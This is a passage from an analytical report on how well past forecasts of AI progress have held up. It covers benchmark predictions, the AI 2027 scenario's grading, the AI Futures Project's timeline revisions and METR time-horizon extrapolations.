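METR's trend is therefore most useful for forecasting work that resembles METR's tasks, which have a clear goal and can be checked quickly. Even for that work, the forecast should start lower and probably grow more slowly, and the required reliability can matter more than whether growth is linear or exponential. OpenAI's 50% horizon will reach 3.6 hours in May 2027 if it rises by another 82 minutes in the seven months after October, or 5.8 hours if it multiplies by 2.6 again. For the 80% horizon, the same two methods give 20 and 21 minutes.

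## Have forecasters guessed too low or too high?

Forecasters have guessed both too low and too high. People who predicted test scores in 2021 guessed far too low, but a group of 421 people who predicted 2025 scores came close. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress from April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Its authors estimated that progress during the rest of that year was about 65% as fast as predicted. In November 2026, they decided that their later, more cautious forecasts had been too slow.

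### Early forecasts

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. The best model at the time solved about 7% of MATH, a set of school competition problems. The forecasters' central guess was that the score would almost double in a year, to 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, they expected 57.1% and the record reached 67.5%. They were too optimistic about a third test, in which models have to recognise images that someone has tampered with.

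The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The experts gave a probability of 8.6% that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. One result isn't enough to show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but it favours the experts' forecast over theirs by a factor of almost four.

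Forecasts of human-level AI go back much further. Many early forecasters estimated how much computing the human brain does, then assumed exponential growth in computing power to work out when machines would match it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists several forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computing needed to train a brain-like system, had a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms improved faster than he expected. Moravec's first date was clearly too early, and it is too soon to judge the others.

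### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the leading companies were getting less out of larger training runs than they had hoped. OpenAI's next big model, which it later released as GPT-4.5, had apparently improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many readers concluded that progress in AI had stalled.

In the twelve months after the reports, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 16 points, compared with about 10 in the twelve months before. But the reports were probably right about pretraining. OpenAI's later figures show that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predicted text almost equally well. The mistake was to treat a slowdown in pretraining as a slowdown in overall progress. Two months before the reports, o1-preview had shown that reinforcement learning could also raise scores.

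Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, jokes that deep learning smashes through the walls it hits, like Godzilla. But according to the AI Futures Project, he takes two possible limits more seriously. Models may need far more data than people to learn the same thing, and they may be unable to keep learning once in use.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where several measures would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. The last column of the table compares the actual rise with what the median participant expected.

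| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
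| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, some participants argued that scores climb quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve, so they predicted scores near the ceiling, which were too high. On Cybench, some didn't extend the existing trend and instead reasoned that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests. A few RE-Bench forecasts were above the highest theoretically possible score.

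The revenue forecast was the worst miss, partly because it started from an outdated figure. AI Digest gave participants a figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many of the participants who explained their forecasts extrapolated exponential growth of only two or three times a year.

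These participants weren't typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task, and more cheaply, by 2030. Even so, they overestimated the next year's scores only on SWE-bench Verified. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were also about as accurate as those who expected them later. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the 2030s, because people also disagree about what benchmarks mean for real work.

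One participant, who wrote up the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence, guessed somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. This is some evidence against the view that benchmark scores improve faster than usefulness, although revenue also depends on how much companies spend on trying AI out.

### A scenario that ran ahead

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models fully automate coding early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. Time horizons in the scenario grow faster than exponentially, partly because AI speeds up AI research. The other reason is a mathematical argument that the AI Futures Project sets out in its later model. A system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. If such a system will one day exist, growth must therefore become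 faster than exponential at some point. The argument doesn't determine when that happens, and it depends on what a horizon of, say, a thousand years would mean.

According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's authors, most of the team expected things to take longer, and readers could think of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed rather than the team's median. It would therefore have been surprising if actual progress had been as fast as the scenario.

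In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's numbers. The grade is a pace p. If the scenario puts an event s months after April 2025, the event arrives after

t = s/p months.

At 65% of the predicted pace, coding would be automated 32 months after publication instead of 21, in December 2027 rather than January 2027. Superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 rather than at the end of 2027. Slower expected growth in computing and staff moved these dates further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

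| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, central path of the underlying model | – | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon, path on the published graph | – | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

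The last two rows come from the same forecast. Its original graph, which most readers will have seen, contained an error. At the end of 2025, METR's trend was almost exactly on schedule compared with the curve the model should have produced, but a third too slow compared with the curve in that graph.

The overall figure of 65% also depends on the averaging method, since it is based on averages within categories such as benchmarks, revenue and compute. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the fifteen are about compute, which was mostly on pace. A separate estimate of how much AI speeds up software research scored only 17%, which lowered the overall figure. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one author explained that this score was low mostly because the team had reduced its estimate of the initial speed-up. The low score therefore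 mostly reflects a starting point that was too high, which is a different error from predicting too fast a rise.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more favorable. It found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and estimated that progress was only a month behind. But covering five months of the scenario in six months is 83% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the delay would keep growing, and automated coding would arrive four months late.

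*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the scenario's grade had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. Some of that rise may be an artefact of dropping older predictions from the calculation. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and SWE-bench Verified had been one of the scenario's clearest misses. Lifland and his colleagues also marked down parts of the story about mid-2026. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI companies into one national project, which had not happened.

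Progress on time horizons has probably fallen further behind the scenario since. The scenario's central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. In the spring, METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 23 hours after nine months. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the original scenario overstates the length of real research tasks by more than 100 times, though he grants that its authors had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work.

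### How one team changed its mind

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts over time to show how its views have changed. It defines an automated coder as an AI so good that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is a stronger system that also makes human AI researchers unnecessary.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
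| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Before the period in the table, the forecasts had moved the other way. The team's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. Most of the change came from a better treatment of how AI speeds up research, and little of it came from new evidence. The old model had given more weight to speed-ups that occur before coding is fully automated.

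Progress was then faster than the new model had predicted. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of 4 months, that change alone makes his forecast date for an automated coder about six months earlier.

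The largest revision followed METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If the pace would have risen by a fifth anyway, AI multiplied it by about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that this speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. The comparable figure in the example above is about 2.7, because overall progress also depends on training compute, so software research has to speed up by more than the overall pace does.

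Even the most aggressive version of their own model, from less than three months earlier, put the probability of a speed-up this large below 4%. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected it either, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Anthropic withheld some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate that changed these forecasts most. If Ord's reading of the same chart is right and the pace rose only 1.4-fold, the speed-up is much less surprising.

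Lifland and colleagues then forecast the superhuman researcher by several routes.

| What they extended | Assumed shape | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models' "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | Straight line at the recent, faster pace | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Exponential | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Recent trend, with no feedback | late 2027 |
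| Research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | The gain per point itself rises in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | Feedback from automation | February 2027 |

The straight line gives an earlier date than the exponential because the two extrapolate different quantities. On these figures, the choice of what to measure matters at least as much as the choice between a straight line and a curve.

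### Why the same data give different dates

A forecaster who extends a trend to a milestone needs a starting value, a growth rate, a curve shape and a threshold for reaching the milestone. People who look at the same METR chart can disagree about all four. The next table uses a starting 80% horizon of 4 hours in spring 2026 and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Growth of the 80% horizon | Reaches one working year | Reaches three working years |
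| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 7 months | mid-2031 | mid-2032 |
| Doubles every 4 months | spring 2029 | autumn 2029 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | spring 2028 | summer 2028 |

The shape of the curve matters less here than many people argue, because all the rows share the first few doublings. Changing the doubling time from 7 months to 4 moves the date by more than two years, while letting the doublings speed up moves it by about a year.

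The starting value can matter even more. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred a method based on coding uplift U, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they let the part above 1 grow exponentially:

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d).

Kokotajlo estimated that AI's present uplift, a measure of how useful it is today, was 2, and that an automated coder would arrive when uplift reached 20. He expected the part of the uplift above 1 to double every 5 months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. But he regarded 1.04, from a METR trial, as something like a lower bound for the present uplift, while an Anthropic staff survey in April had averaged 4. Changing only the present uplift moves the date to spring 2030 with the lower bound and to September 2027 with the survey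 average.

Forecasts also depend on how a milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. It is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. Their answers also changed depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given probability. The academics probably hadn't thought about either milestone for long.

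The spread therefore looks wider than the underlying disagreement when people quote dates without saying what they are dates for.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
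| Prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold, late 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 50% by 2030 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Every occupation fully automated | 2116 |

The first two rows assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. If the companies agree to slow down in 2027 and no such researcher appears, that forecast will be untested. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi writes that he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to such a researcher appeared by the end of 2028, but he thinks some people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. He also argues that many of the people who revised their dates in November were responding to evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

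### Does the record show a bias?

If forecasters are unbiased, outcomes should be above their median forecast about half the time. AI Digest's survey had seven questions with numerical answers. The median was too low on five of them, including RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where it missed only slightly. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified and on how many Americans would name technology as their country's most important problem. Unbiased forecasts would be too low on five or more of seven independent questions 23% of the time. These questions aren't independent, since one good model can raise all the benchmark scores at once, so the evidence for a bias is even weaker than that figure suggests.

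The earlier misses weren't chosen at random, so combining them with the survey would make the evidence look stronger than it is. People still discuss the MATH forecast because it was so wrong, and they would have forgotten one that missed by a single percentage point. Successful forecasters also get more attention. Astral Codex Ten thinks that someone who overlooked the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the coming years could take it for a slightly garbled history of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, and the story's success is part of why *AI 2027* found such a large audience. Others must have written stories in 2021 that turned out to be wrong, but hardly anyone looks them up.

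Forecasters also tend to follow the most recent news. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved its forecast later because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress, and said that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably need a trend-breaking breakthrough. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their forecasts later in 2025, for mostly different reasons. Over the next year, Anthropic's models improved much faster. The forecasters' caution was reasonable on the evidence they had, but what followed suggests that the direction of one round of revisions, including the round of November 2026, is a poor guide to the direction of the next.

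Some forecasts will soon come due. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that a probability of about 6%. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a critic of the scenario, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. METR estimates that by October 2026 AI was already responsible for most of a doubling in one company's pace, which many people would call meaningful. The critic could reply that people still direct the research. Because the prediction doesn't include a number or a test, both sides will be able to say they were right.
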